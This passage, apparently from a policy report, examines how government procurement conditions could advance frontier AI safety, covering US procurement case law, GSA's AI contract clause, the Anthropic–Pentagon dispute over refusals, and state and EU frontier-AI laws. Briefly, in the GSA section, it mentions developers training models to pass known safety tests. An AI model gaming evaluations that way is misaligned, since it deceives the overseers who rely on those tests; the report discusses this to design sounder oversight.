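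Seven years later, the Court upheld a much more detailed labour condition. A judge had ordered a Massachusetts water agency to clean up Boston Harbor, at an estimated cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, and had made no allowance for strike delays. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement in which the building unions promised not to strike for ten years. In return, contractors had to hire mainly through the unions, and workers had to join a union within seven days. The agency required every successful bidder and subcontractor to accept the agreement, and an association of non-union builders sued.

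The Court, again unanimous, held that the agency was acting as a customer. The agency wanted the work done quickly and cheaply, private developers could sign the same kind of agreement, and the condition applied to only one job. Wisconsin, by contrast, had penalised conduct unrelated to a firm's work for the state.

Lower courts have not always limited the exception for customers to a single project. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed New York City to use such agreements on multiple construction projects. The Sixth Circuit went further and treated a Michigan law as the act of a customer, even though the law applied statewide and was not limited to a particular period or project. OnLabor's *Notable Decision Michigan Building and Trades Council v. Snyder* describes that ruling as a significant expansion of the exception.

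### Clinton's order on replacing strikers

The federal labour act can also limit the president. In March 1995 President Bill Clinton barred agencies from awarding contracts above $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. He argued in the order that hiring replacements lengthens strikes and deprives the employer of its most experienced workers, so the government gets worse goods and services. A bill to ban the practice for all employers had recently failed in Congress. Contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people, so the order would have achieved much of what the bill proposed.

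The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996). Congress had meant to leave employers free to hire permanent replacements, and the president could not use contracts to take that freedom away.

The D.C. Circuit later upheld an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices telling workers they did not have to join a union. In *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), the court classed this order as regulation too, because it applied to government purchases generally, but found no conflict with the labour act, which neither protected nor prohibited an employer's silence about these rights. A challenger relying on preemption therefore has to show that a condition conflicts with federal law, not only that it amounts to regulation.

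### Massachusetts, Burma and the trade rules

In June 1996 Massachusetts barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. The condition covered a company's whole business, so a firm could lose an order for computers because of an oil venture in Burma. A company on the state's list could still win a contract if every comparable offer was more than 10% higher than its own. The trade association that challenged the law had 34 members on the list in 1998. Three members had left Burma after the law passed, though the law may not have been their only reason.

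Three months after Massachusetts passed its law, Congress passed narrower sanctions, which the president could suspend for reasons of national security. Congress also told the president to develop a joint strategy with other countries. The state law applied to foreign companies and existing investments, which the federal sanctions did not cover, and the president could not lift it in exchange for concessions from Burma's rulers.

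In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Massachusetts's Burma law was invalid. Massachusetts argued that the law shared Congress's goal, but the Court replied that Congress had also decided how much pressure to apply. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, noted that the ruling was narrow and unlikely to settle the issue. The Court did not decide whether a state could boycott a country on which Congress had not legislated, and it had never ruled on the many state and city boycotts of apartheid South Africa.

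The Burma law also caused a trade dispute. Governments that join the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement open some of their public contracts to one another's suppliers, and the United States had included contracts by Massachusetts. The version of the agreement then in force allowed only conditions that were essential to ensure bidders could fulfil the contract, and a company's business in Burma doesn't affect whether it can supply computers to Massachusetts. The EU and Japan filed complaints but suspended them after a lower court blocked the law. The complaints then lapsed, so no trade panel ruled on whether the law violated the agreement.

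The agreement's security exception lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms, or when a purchase is indispensable for national security or defence. The Pentagon could easily rely on this exception for AI on classified networks, but a state buying an AI office assistant probably could not. A foreign supplier cannot use the agreement to challenge a state law in American courts, so it would have to persuade its own government to complain.

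### The president's power over contract terms

A president who wants to put a condition in every federal contract usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. The act is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" system of buying, and it lets the president issue the policies and directives he considers necessary to carry it out. Courts have disagreed about how far this power extends.

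The broadest reading of the government's power to set conditions on its suppliers' conduct dates from 1979, a time of high inflation. President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases across the economy. Pay was to rise by no more than 7% a year, and a company's prices were to rise half a percentage point more slowly than they had recently. Companies with federal contracts above $5 million, however, had to certify that they were complying. Officials expected this requirement to cover about $50 billion of purchases, or 65% to 70% of federal procurement spending.

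Labour unions sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the programme in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The court required a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between a condition and economy or efficiency in procurement. It accepted that, although the government might sometimes have to reject the lowest bidder, lower inflation would save it more money overall. The court added that its ruling did not give the president unlimited authority to set conditions.

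The test proved easy to pass. Bush's order on union notices claimed that workers who know their rights are more productive. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit conceded that one could argue "with a straight face" that the notices would have no effect on productivity or would reduce it, but it found enough of a connection under the lenient standard from Carter's case.

Other courts took a stricter view of President Joe Biden's vaccine mandate. In 2021 Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause that made nearly all federal contractors follow a task force's guidance, which required their employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. According to the summary of the Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the mandate covered even employees who only shared a workplace with someone doing contract work.

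The Eleventh Circuit found that the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors probably exceeded the president's authority. It read the Procurement Act as letting the president direct officials as they carry out the act's specific provisions, such as those on competition between bidders. The power to set contract terms did not show that Congress also meant to grant a general power to require vaccination, according to a passage quoted in Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President's Authority*. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also doubted that the president had this power.

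The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, disagreed and upheld the mandate in April 2023, as JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Green Lights Contractor* reports. The court vacated its decision after Biden ended the mandate, because there was nothing left to dispute.

Under the lenient approach, the president needs a plausible argument that a condition will save money. The stricter approach also requires a provision of the statute that covers that kind of condition. Since the Supreme Court has not chosen between them, whether a condition survives may depend on where someone challenges it. Congress can avoid this problem by writing the condition into a statute, as it did with the clause against human trafficking.

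### Speech outside the funded programme

Even Congress must respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2003 it offered money to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups worried that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and restrict what they could say in their privately funded work.

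In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court sided with the groups by six votes to two. The government may choose which activities it funds and insist that its money not be used to promote something it opposes, but it may not use that money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. An organisation cannot hold one official belief while spending the grant and another the rest of the time, so the required policy inevitably affected its speech outside the programme too.

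That case concerned grants, but the Court has also protected government contractors from retaliation for their speech, so its reasoning probably extends to purchases. A clause that made an AI developer publicly endorse the government's views on AI risk would then be open to challenge. A supplier would have a weaker argument against a condition on its conduct, such as the wages it pays.

### Three conditions on an AI developer

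The table applies these cases to three possible conditions. It is analysis, not settled law:

| Condition | Set by a state for its own purchases | Set by presidential order for federal purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model must pass safety tests | Very likely lawful | Very likely lawful |
| The developer must report incidents involving the model it supplies | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
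| The developer may not train any model above a set size without outside approval | Probably regulation, and open to challenge on several grounds | Doubtful unless Congress authorises it |

The safety test is a condition on the product, which any careful customer might set. The judges in Carter's case listed quality and suitability among the ordinary concerns of procurement, and the stricter courts did not question an agency's power to specify what it buys.

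Incident reports also concern the supplier's performance, because a fault in the model could harm the government office that uses it. If the same model leaks a bank's files, the office has good reason to want to know. The connection to performance is weaker when the incident involves an experimental model that the developer never sells. A free-speech objection would probably fail if the clause required only facts about the product.

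The training limit would be much harder to defend because, like Wisconsin's blacklist, it concerns conduct unrelated to the contract. A state's own words could also weaken its defense. California's governor signed an order on AI vendors in March 2026 that praises procurement as a tool to "shape market behavior", according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. A company challenging a condition set under that order could quote the phrase as evidence that California was acting as a regulator.

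Wisconsin lost, however, because Congress had already given a federal board authority over the subject. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI developers, so a state's training limit might survive a preemption challenge today but fail if Congress passes such a law. President Trump's order against state AI laws does not affect state procurement, according to Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*, but a limit on models the state never buys might not count as procurement under the order.

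The state would also face the Constitution's limits on state rules that burden trade between states. A state loses its exemption from these limits when it acts as a regulator rather than a customer. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the best-known state laws on frontier AI to survive such challenges. It thinks a law would probably fail if it burdened only out-of-state developers to give local ones an advantage. A training limit that treated all developers alike would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving this kind of challenge. Developers might also argue that training a model is a form of speech, a question courts have not settled.

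A president would have to connect the training limit to economy or efficiency in federal purchasing. Government lawyers could argue that a disaster caused by one of a developer's other models would interrupt the services agencies rely on. They could also cite the equal-employment clause, which for decades covered contractors' factories unrelated to the contract. An appeals court upheld a related order partly because excluding minority workers from the labour pool would raise the government's costs over time. These arguments might satisfy the D.C. Circuit, but the judges who rejected the vaccine mandate would probably ask where Congress had given the president power over AI training.

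Officials can also apply pressure without a general rule. A presidential order of 2026 invites developers to let the government test frontier models before release, and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Tillipman (2026) argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that procurement could make the tests compulsory in practice. An agency might first give bidders credit for taking part and later make it a minimum requirement. Main suppliers could then demand the same of developers that have no government contract. Tillipman adds that developers have seen how Anthropic suffered for defying the government, and that dispute is in court.

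Tillipman does not examine how the cases on regulation would apply. Those cases suggest that an agency would have a stronger legal position if it asked for tests of the model it was buying rather than of everything the developer trains. For example, it could require a month of outside testing before its own staff use a model. The developer could still release the model to other customers during that month, or choose to wait for the results.

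## What government contracts for AI require now

American agencies that buy a chatbot can test it for safety and stop using it whenever they like. Those rights come from clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) put into force on 19 October 2026. Most of the clause is about protecting government data. Its first draft would also have barred suppliers' AI from refusing government requests because of the suppliers' own policies.

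### Which purchases the GSA clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, or a product in which an LLM is an important feature. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists assistants, agents and document tools among the examples. The product must also handle government data, so the clause does not apply if an agency buys accounting software and never uses the built-in chatbot. It also does not normally cover a consultancy that uses a chatbot only on its own internal systems.

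GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts, according to K. Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA planned to include it in the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government can order from. A supplier that rejects the terms could therefore lose many customers at once.

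The protected data includes the files officials upload and "government usage context", meaning records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, if a naval office suddenly asks a model hundreds of questions about one foreign port, a log of them might reveal a planned visit, even if no single question reveals much. Cloud hosts, support staff and security firms may see government data only as far as their work on the contract requires.

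### Accuracy, warnings and tests

Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity when someone asks for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. This is one of the few parts of the clause that concern how a developer trains a model, but it is about as hard to enforce as the "good-faith effort" that Los Angeles asked of its uniform suppliers. A model can invent a court case even when its developer tried hard to prevent it.

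A supplier must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. If criminals used the same model to attack a hospital, the supplier would have nothing to report under this rule unless it had also violated the clause.

The warning most relevant to safety, due within seven days, covers material changes that weaken the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increase bias, or make its answers less truthful. For example, if a developer removed a filter that blocks instructions for writing malware, the supplier would have to tell agencies. The rule does not cover a new version that is much better at writing malware but keeps the same filter. The supplier is also the first to judge whether a change is material, and it may not want to alarm a customer.

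Government testing can make up for some of this. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could use these to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with making a biological weapon. But the wording doesn't require the agency to run such checks, and it doesn't set a score that the model has to reach.

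Under the March draft, the government could use its own benchmarks without disclosing the data or methods. The law firm Baker Botts complained that a supplier would have no way to challenge the results before the government acted on them. The complaint is fair for bias tests, because people disagree about the right answers. There is also a good reason to keep safety tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, much as one uniform factory rehearsed for its audits.

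If an agency dislikes what it finds, it can suspend use of the model "at any time". If it terminates an order because the supplier is at fault, the supplier may also have to pay the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the affected order's value. An agency with a second model available can suspend the first without much disruption, so suspension is a more believable penalty than debarment. Suspension protects the agency's staff but does not require the developer to withdraw the model from anyone else.

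The government can also use these powers for political aims. It may test for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as for bias and safety. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds this term unclear and worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final wording leaves less room for this than the drafts did, but still leaves some. Officials could misuse an undefined safety test in the same way.

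### The companies behind the supplier

Many agencies will get their AI from a company that did not build the model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool queries a large developer's model under standard online terms the firm cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, the firm would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause.

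In June, GSA issued a revised draft that divided companies into four roles, such as developer and system operator, with separate terms for each. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the draft still left suppliers responsible for AI companies that might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

The final clause has a simpler flow-down requirement, under which a supplier must pass the clause on to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data. The chipmaker Nvidia had argued in its comments that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

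Applying the clause to companies that handle government data makes sense for protecting the data, but it leaves a gap for safety. If a reseller runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers, the company that trained the model never handles government data. The reseller must comply with the clause, but the developer has no obligations to the government. The small firm in the earlier example would still have to pass the clause on to the developer, because the firm's questions go to the developer's servers.

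The supplier must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors and document this with their written attestations and its own records. These are declarations, a form of checking that worked poorly for cybersecurity at American defence contractors. The government also has the right to test the model's behaviour independently, but testing a chatbot's answers can't show who has read the files on a subcontractor's server.

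Some of the clause's rules concern where AI comes from. In March, GSA wanted suppliers to use only "American AI Systems", which its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". That definition is hard to apply to a system with an American model, training data labelled in Kenya, and chips made in Taiwan. The final clause still has requirements on foreign control, but suppliers need not pass them on for models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models with only published weights.

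### How the drafts changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it, as reported in Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it altogether. The final version is narrower than the first in most respects:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
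|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI a contractor supplies or uses in its work | LLMs a contractor supplies or uses | LLM products the government buys |
| Accuracy and bias | "Unbiased AI principles" | A stricter duty to follow the same principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Notice within 72 hours | Incidents, without a definition | Any known failure to comply | Material violations |
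| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Companies behind the supplier | Anyone who provides the AI, even indirectly | Separate terms for four roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |

Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June version of the 72-hour rule, which is limited to material violations. This limit spares suppliers from filing many trivial reports, but officials may miss a pattern of small failures that precedes a large one.

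The June draft already included the seven-day warning about weaker guardrails, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The warning stayed in after a round of comments in which companies won many other concessions, which suggests that suppliers can accept a modest duty to report on safety.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Two provisions in the March draft would have weakened suppliers' safeguards. One would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the other, the AI "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service from the supplier.

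GSA published this draft in the same week that the Pentagon formally acted against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon had barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. The government then told agencies to stop using the company's products, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company.

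Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco blocked most of the measures while the case continued. The judge found that the company was likely to show that officials had retaliated against it for its public criticism. Such an injunction does not require the military to buy from Anthropic, and by June the Pentagon had moved most of its AI work to other suppliers.

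The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer to voters and Anthropic does not. Congress passes laws on surveillance and war, and courts interpret them. It also argues that a company that sells the army a truck does not choose where the army drives it, and that a commander cannot plan around software that might not carry out an order because of its supplier's policy. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations.

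Critics reply that the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. The government can lawfully buy large amounts of data about Americans, such as their phones' location records. Until recently it lacked the staff to combine and read all this data, but a model could do that for millions of people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That is partly a claim about the product, and the maker may know more about the product than the customer does. The maker of an army truck, for example, can refuse to certify it for a load that would break its axles.

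The democratic argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish a supplier that declines the terms. Procurement conditions depend on consent, and a company has little choice if declining a contract means risking the loss of its other customers.

The March draft would have applied the Pentagon's demand to every AI supplier covered by the clause. Burr & Forman read the draft's wording on refusals as a response to the dispute, and Baker Botts said the draft would make the demand a standard contract term.

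A developer trains some refusals into a model's weights and adds other safeguards around the finished model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. GSA specified that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so its rule on refusals seems to have been meant to remove the added safeguards. Gibson Dunn doubts in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) that the difference would mean much in practice. Critics cited in Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* also note that safety behaviour from training is hard to separate out or switch off.

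The rule also conflicted with the draft's requirement that answers be truthful. For example, a developer may program its assistant not to recommend drug doses because the model often gets them wrong. Under the draft, a government clinic could have insisted on an answer, and the supplier might then have violated the truthfulness requirement by giving a wrong one.

By June, GSA had dropped the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's account of the final clause mentions neither that licence nor a ban on refusals. The final clause still overrides a supplier's terms where the two conflict. For example, the government's right to test a model would override terms that forbade customers from running automated tests on it. Because the clause governs GSA's contracts, the Pentagon can still ask for any-lawful-use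 terms in the contracts it negotiates itself.

The episode shows a risk of using procurement for AI safety. A clause that overrides suppliers' policies can require a safeguard or forbid one, and GSA proposed forbidding one in only a few lines of draft text.

### The budget office memos

The GSA clause stems from instructions to agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its memo M-25-22 of April 2025 covers buying AI in general. Agencies must write contracts that bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial AI models without the agency's explicit consent. They must also avoid depending on one supplier, for example by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere. OMB also tells agencies in the memo to favour American AI, and GSA turned this preference into a strict requirement in its March draft.

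The second memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out a presidential order against what the order calls "woke AI". Agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. They must obtain basic documents from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. The memo thus implies that buyers should read a supplier's limits on use before they buy, whereas GSA's March draft would have let buyers ignore many of those limits.

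The principles nearly disappeared from GSA's final clause, though suppliers must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" but noted that GSA's options are limited while the presidential order stands.

OMB also declares in M-26-04 that compliance is "material to contract eligibility and payment". This wording, like the new clause against diversity programmes, could expose suppliers to triple damages under the False Claims Act. Baker Botts warns that every invoice from a non-compliant supplier could count as a separate false claim.

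The Supreme Court has held, however, that a breach is not material just because the government calls it material. In one case, a lower court found a breach immaterial because the government had known about it and kept buying. A buyer that overlooks breaches of a safety condition may therefore find it harder to sue over them later.

### Early access without a contract

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, addresses the dangers of frontier AI more directly than any of these purchasing rules. It provides for a classified assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities and for developers to give the government access to models before release. An agency that tests a model before release can learn about a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to fix it. Under the GSA clause, the government instead tests a model it is buying, which may already have millions of other users.

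Developers take part under the order voluntarily, and the government does not offer a contract in return, so the order is not a purchasing condition. Developers can share their models even if they sell nothing to the government, and can decline without breaking any federal contracts they hold, however large. Tillipman has suggested that agencies might give bidders credit for taking part, but agencies would have to write that into their own competitions and contracts.

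### California, Europe and Australia

California's March 2026 order on AI vendors asks state agencies to develop certifications in which vendors explain their policies for preventing illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Vendors might describe rules that apply to all their customers, so the certifications could cover more than the product the state buys. They would still be the vendors' own declarations, and the harms they address come from how people use AI rather than how developers build it. The order also lets California decide for itself whether to buy from a company that the federal government has labelled a supply chain risk.

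The EU's model contractual clauses for AI grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the clauses in 2023 and revised them in 2025 to fit the EU's AI Act. Public buyers can choose whether to attach them to a contract. The full version covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version is for other AI.

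Under the full version, the supplier must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data and keep technical documentation. The system must record its operations, allow human oversight and be accurate and secure. These duties cover more of how an AI system is made than the GSA clause does. A city buying a hiring tool can ask which data the supplier trained it on and whether that data under-represents women.

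However, the duties apply only to the system that the city is buying, as one would expect under EU rules that require contract conditions to be linked to the subject matter of the contract. These duties suit a hiring tool better than a frontier model. The tool's supplier may have built it on another company's general-purpose model and know little about how that company trained or tested the model.

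Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses for federal buyers. Some cover suppliers that use AI while providing another service, such as a consultancy writing a report, and require them to get the buyer's approval first. GSA abandoned broad rules for this kind of use after companies complained that contractors would have to trace the AI in every analytics program and coding assistant they used.

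### What the duties concern

The table below sorts the main duties in the GSA clause, the OMB memos and the European and Australian clauses. It leaves out California's certifications, which the state's order only asked agencies to develop, and Executive Order 14409, which places no duties on suppliers.

| What the duty concerns | Duty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product or service | Protect government data | GSA |
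| Product or service | Report material violations within 72 hours | GSA |
| Product or service | Report weaker guardrails within seven days | GSA |
| Product or service | Allow government tests, including for safety | GSA |
| Product or service | Accept suspension at any time | GSA |
| Product or service | Provide a use policy and a model card | OMB |
| Product or service | Allow the agency to move its data elsewhere | OMB |
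| Product or service | Keep records, allow human oversight, and be accurate and secure | EU |
| How it is made | Make reasonable efforts towards accuracy in design and training | GSA |
| How it is made | Provide documents and testing methods on bias | GSA |
| How it is made | Vet subcontractors and pass the clause on | GSA |
| How it is made | Manage risks and use suitable training data | EU |
| How it is made | Get approval before using AI to provide a service | Australia |
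| Whole company | Meet limits on foreign control | GSA |
| Whole company | Do not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent | OMB |

None of these 15 duties directly addresses severe risks that arise while a developer is building a model. A supplier could meet all of them and still leave the weights of its next model poorly protected, or internally use a dangerous model that it never sells. Two of the duties, the seven-day warning and the government's tests, might reveal a dangerous product, but only once the government is buying it.

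The ban on training with government data restricts how a developer makes even those models that the government may never buy. It is easy to justify legally because the government is protecting its own data. A limit on how much computing power the developer uses for those models would have no such connection to the purchase.

The American military may soon require more. In the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress called for security requirements covering AI source code, model weights and training methods, according to Baker Botts. These requirements would address the theft of a model from its developer. They would also be backed by statute, whereas GSA can withdraw its clause on its own.

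## Which features could carry over to frontier AI safety

Government contracts place few duties on AI developers while they are building a model, but several recent laws impose such duties. A purchase condition is worthwhile only if it adds something to those laws.

### Laws that already bind developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A developer is large if it has begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Public buyers can rarely impose duties this broad, because the duties extend to models the government never buys.

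Under SB 53, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, usually every three months. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

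Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day and also allows 72 hours. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Fines in New York and Illinois are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earns $1 million in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year.

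The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion a year. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

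These laws still leave gaps. SB 53 sets no particular standard for a developer's framework, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer can comply by following a lax framework, and can weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In all three states, the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a developer's best model, and the developer would have nothing to report until somebody used them to do harm.

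A government office that uses the model may not hear about an incident even when the developer reports it. The three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework. A contract could entitle the buyer to direct notice of incidents and its own remedy for violations.

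None of the three state laws requires a developer to pass an outside test before releasing a model. The EU's AI Office can commission independent evaluations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but a ministry cannot count on the office to examine a model before the ministry uses it.

### How frontier AI differs from earlier purchases

Sweatshops also harm people before the buyer sees the product. But a factory sews shirts every day, so a new contract can change working conditions the following week. A developer has usually finished training a model by the time a ministry buys it, so the ministry can influence only later models. If the developer releases a new model every six months, a three-year contract would cover about six models, and a test report on the first would soon be out of date.

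Severe failures are also rare, which makes a supplier's record a poor guide to its safety. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless developer would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one. Safety conditions therefore have to rely on evidence available before a disaster, such as test results and near misses.

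Few companies develop frontier AI, which weakens a buyer's bargaining position but makes checking much easier. The Pentagon had too few assessors for its suppliers, and labour monitors could visit only a fraction of the factories, but a dozen thorough investigations would probably cover every frontier AI developer.

### A common standard and useful disclosure

Californian cities could rely on LEED, a shared building standard with features an inspector could verify. Frontier AI has no equivalent, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, comes closest. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. But a shared text is of limited use without an agreed way to measure the risks it covers. In a comment on plans for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that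 the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist. It expected them to take years to develop.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, doubts that general standards can work for AI. In the Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024), he points out that a laboratory can establish that a paint is safe for toys without knowing which toy it will go on, but the risks of AI depend on how people use it. A system that sorts emails harmlessly might do great damage if it decided who received benefits.

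This is a good objection to general certificates of fairness or accuracy, but it is less convincing for the most severe risks. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon has that ability whether a tax office or a school buys it. Its safeguards may differ between customers, but testers can examine those too.

For now, a buyer could ask for evidence that the developer followed the Code of Practice or an equivalent for the model on offer. It could add a few specific tests, starting with the national-security tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs under voluntary agreements with developers. A model that passed could still be unsafe, because passing would show only that testers had not found certain dangers.

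Monitors found a garment factory's address useful, but they would learn almost nothing from a data centre's address about how a developer trained a model. It would be more useful for the developer to disclose the exact version of the model, test results from training, the names of outside testers, and how long the developer had used the model internally before release. The state laws already require large developers to publish summaries of some of this information, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

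Buyers can ask developers for too much information. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment that the think tank Foundation for American Innovation filed on GSA's draft AI clause, urges agencies to request only the documents they need. It notes that the White House budget office has advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A monitor can do a lot without a copy of the weights, as long as it can query the model freely and read the developer's test records.

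A developer's employees are probably the closest counterpart to the garment workers whom monitors interviewed away from the factory. The developer's employees may know that a team skipped a test or that managers ignored a bad result. California bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a severe danger, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. A contract could require the developer to give its safety staff the monitor's contact details and let them speak to the monitor without a manager present.

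### Points for the safest bidder

Buyers can easily rank recycled products by their percentage of recycled material, but AI safety has no comparable measure. A weak model may pass every test for dangerous abilities because it can't do much, while a stronger model with better safeguards fails one. Buyers could more easily award points for the number of safety researchers a developer employs, but this would favour large companies and have little to do with the assistant a ministry is buying. The EU's Court of Justice rejected Austria's electricity criterion for similar reasons.

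Very low prices can also outweigh any difference in safety scores. Suppose price is worth 50 points under the common formula used earlier for police shirts, and safety is worth 10. If one developer charges €1 and its rival charges €1 million, the rival gets almost no points for price, and even a perfect safety score against zero won't close the gap. This could easily happen, given that developers made $1 offers to US agencies in 2025.

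A buyer would do better to make protection against severe risks a minimum requirement and award points only for extras it can verify. It could give a bidder points for reporting incidents within 24 hours instead of 72, or for letting outside testers examine each new model for a month instead of a week. It could also fix the price in advance and let bidders compete only on quality.

### A monitor that buyers share

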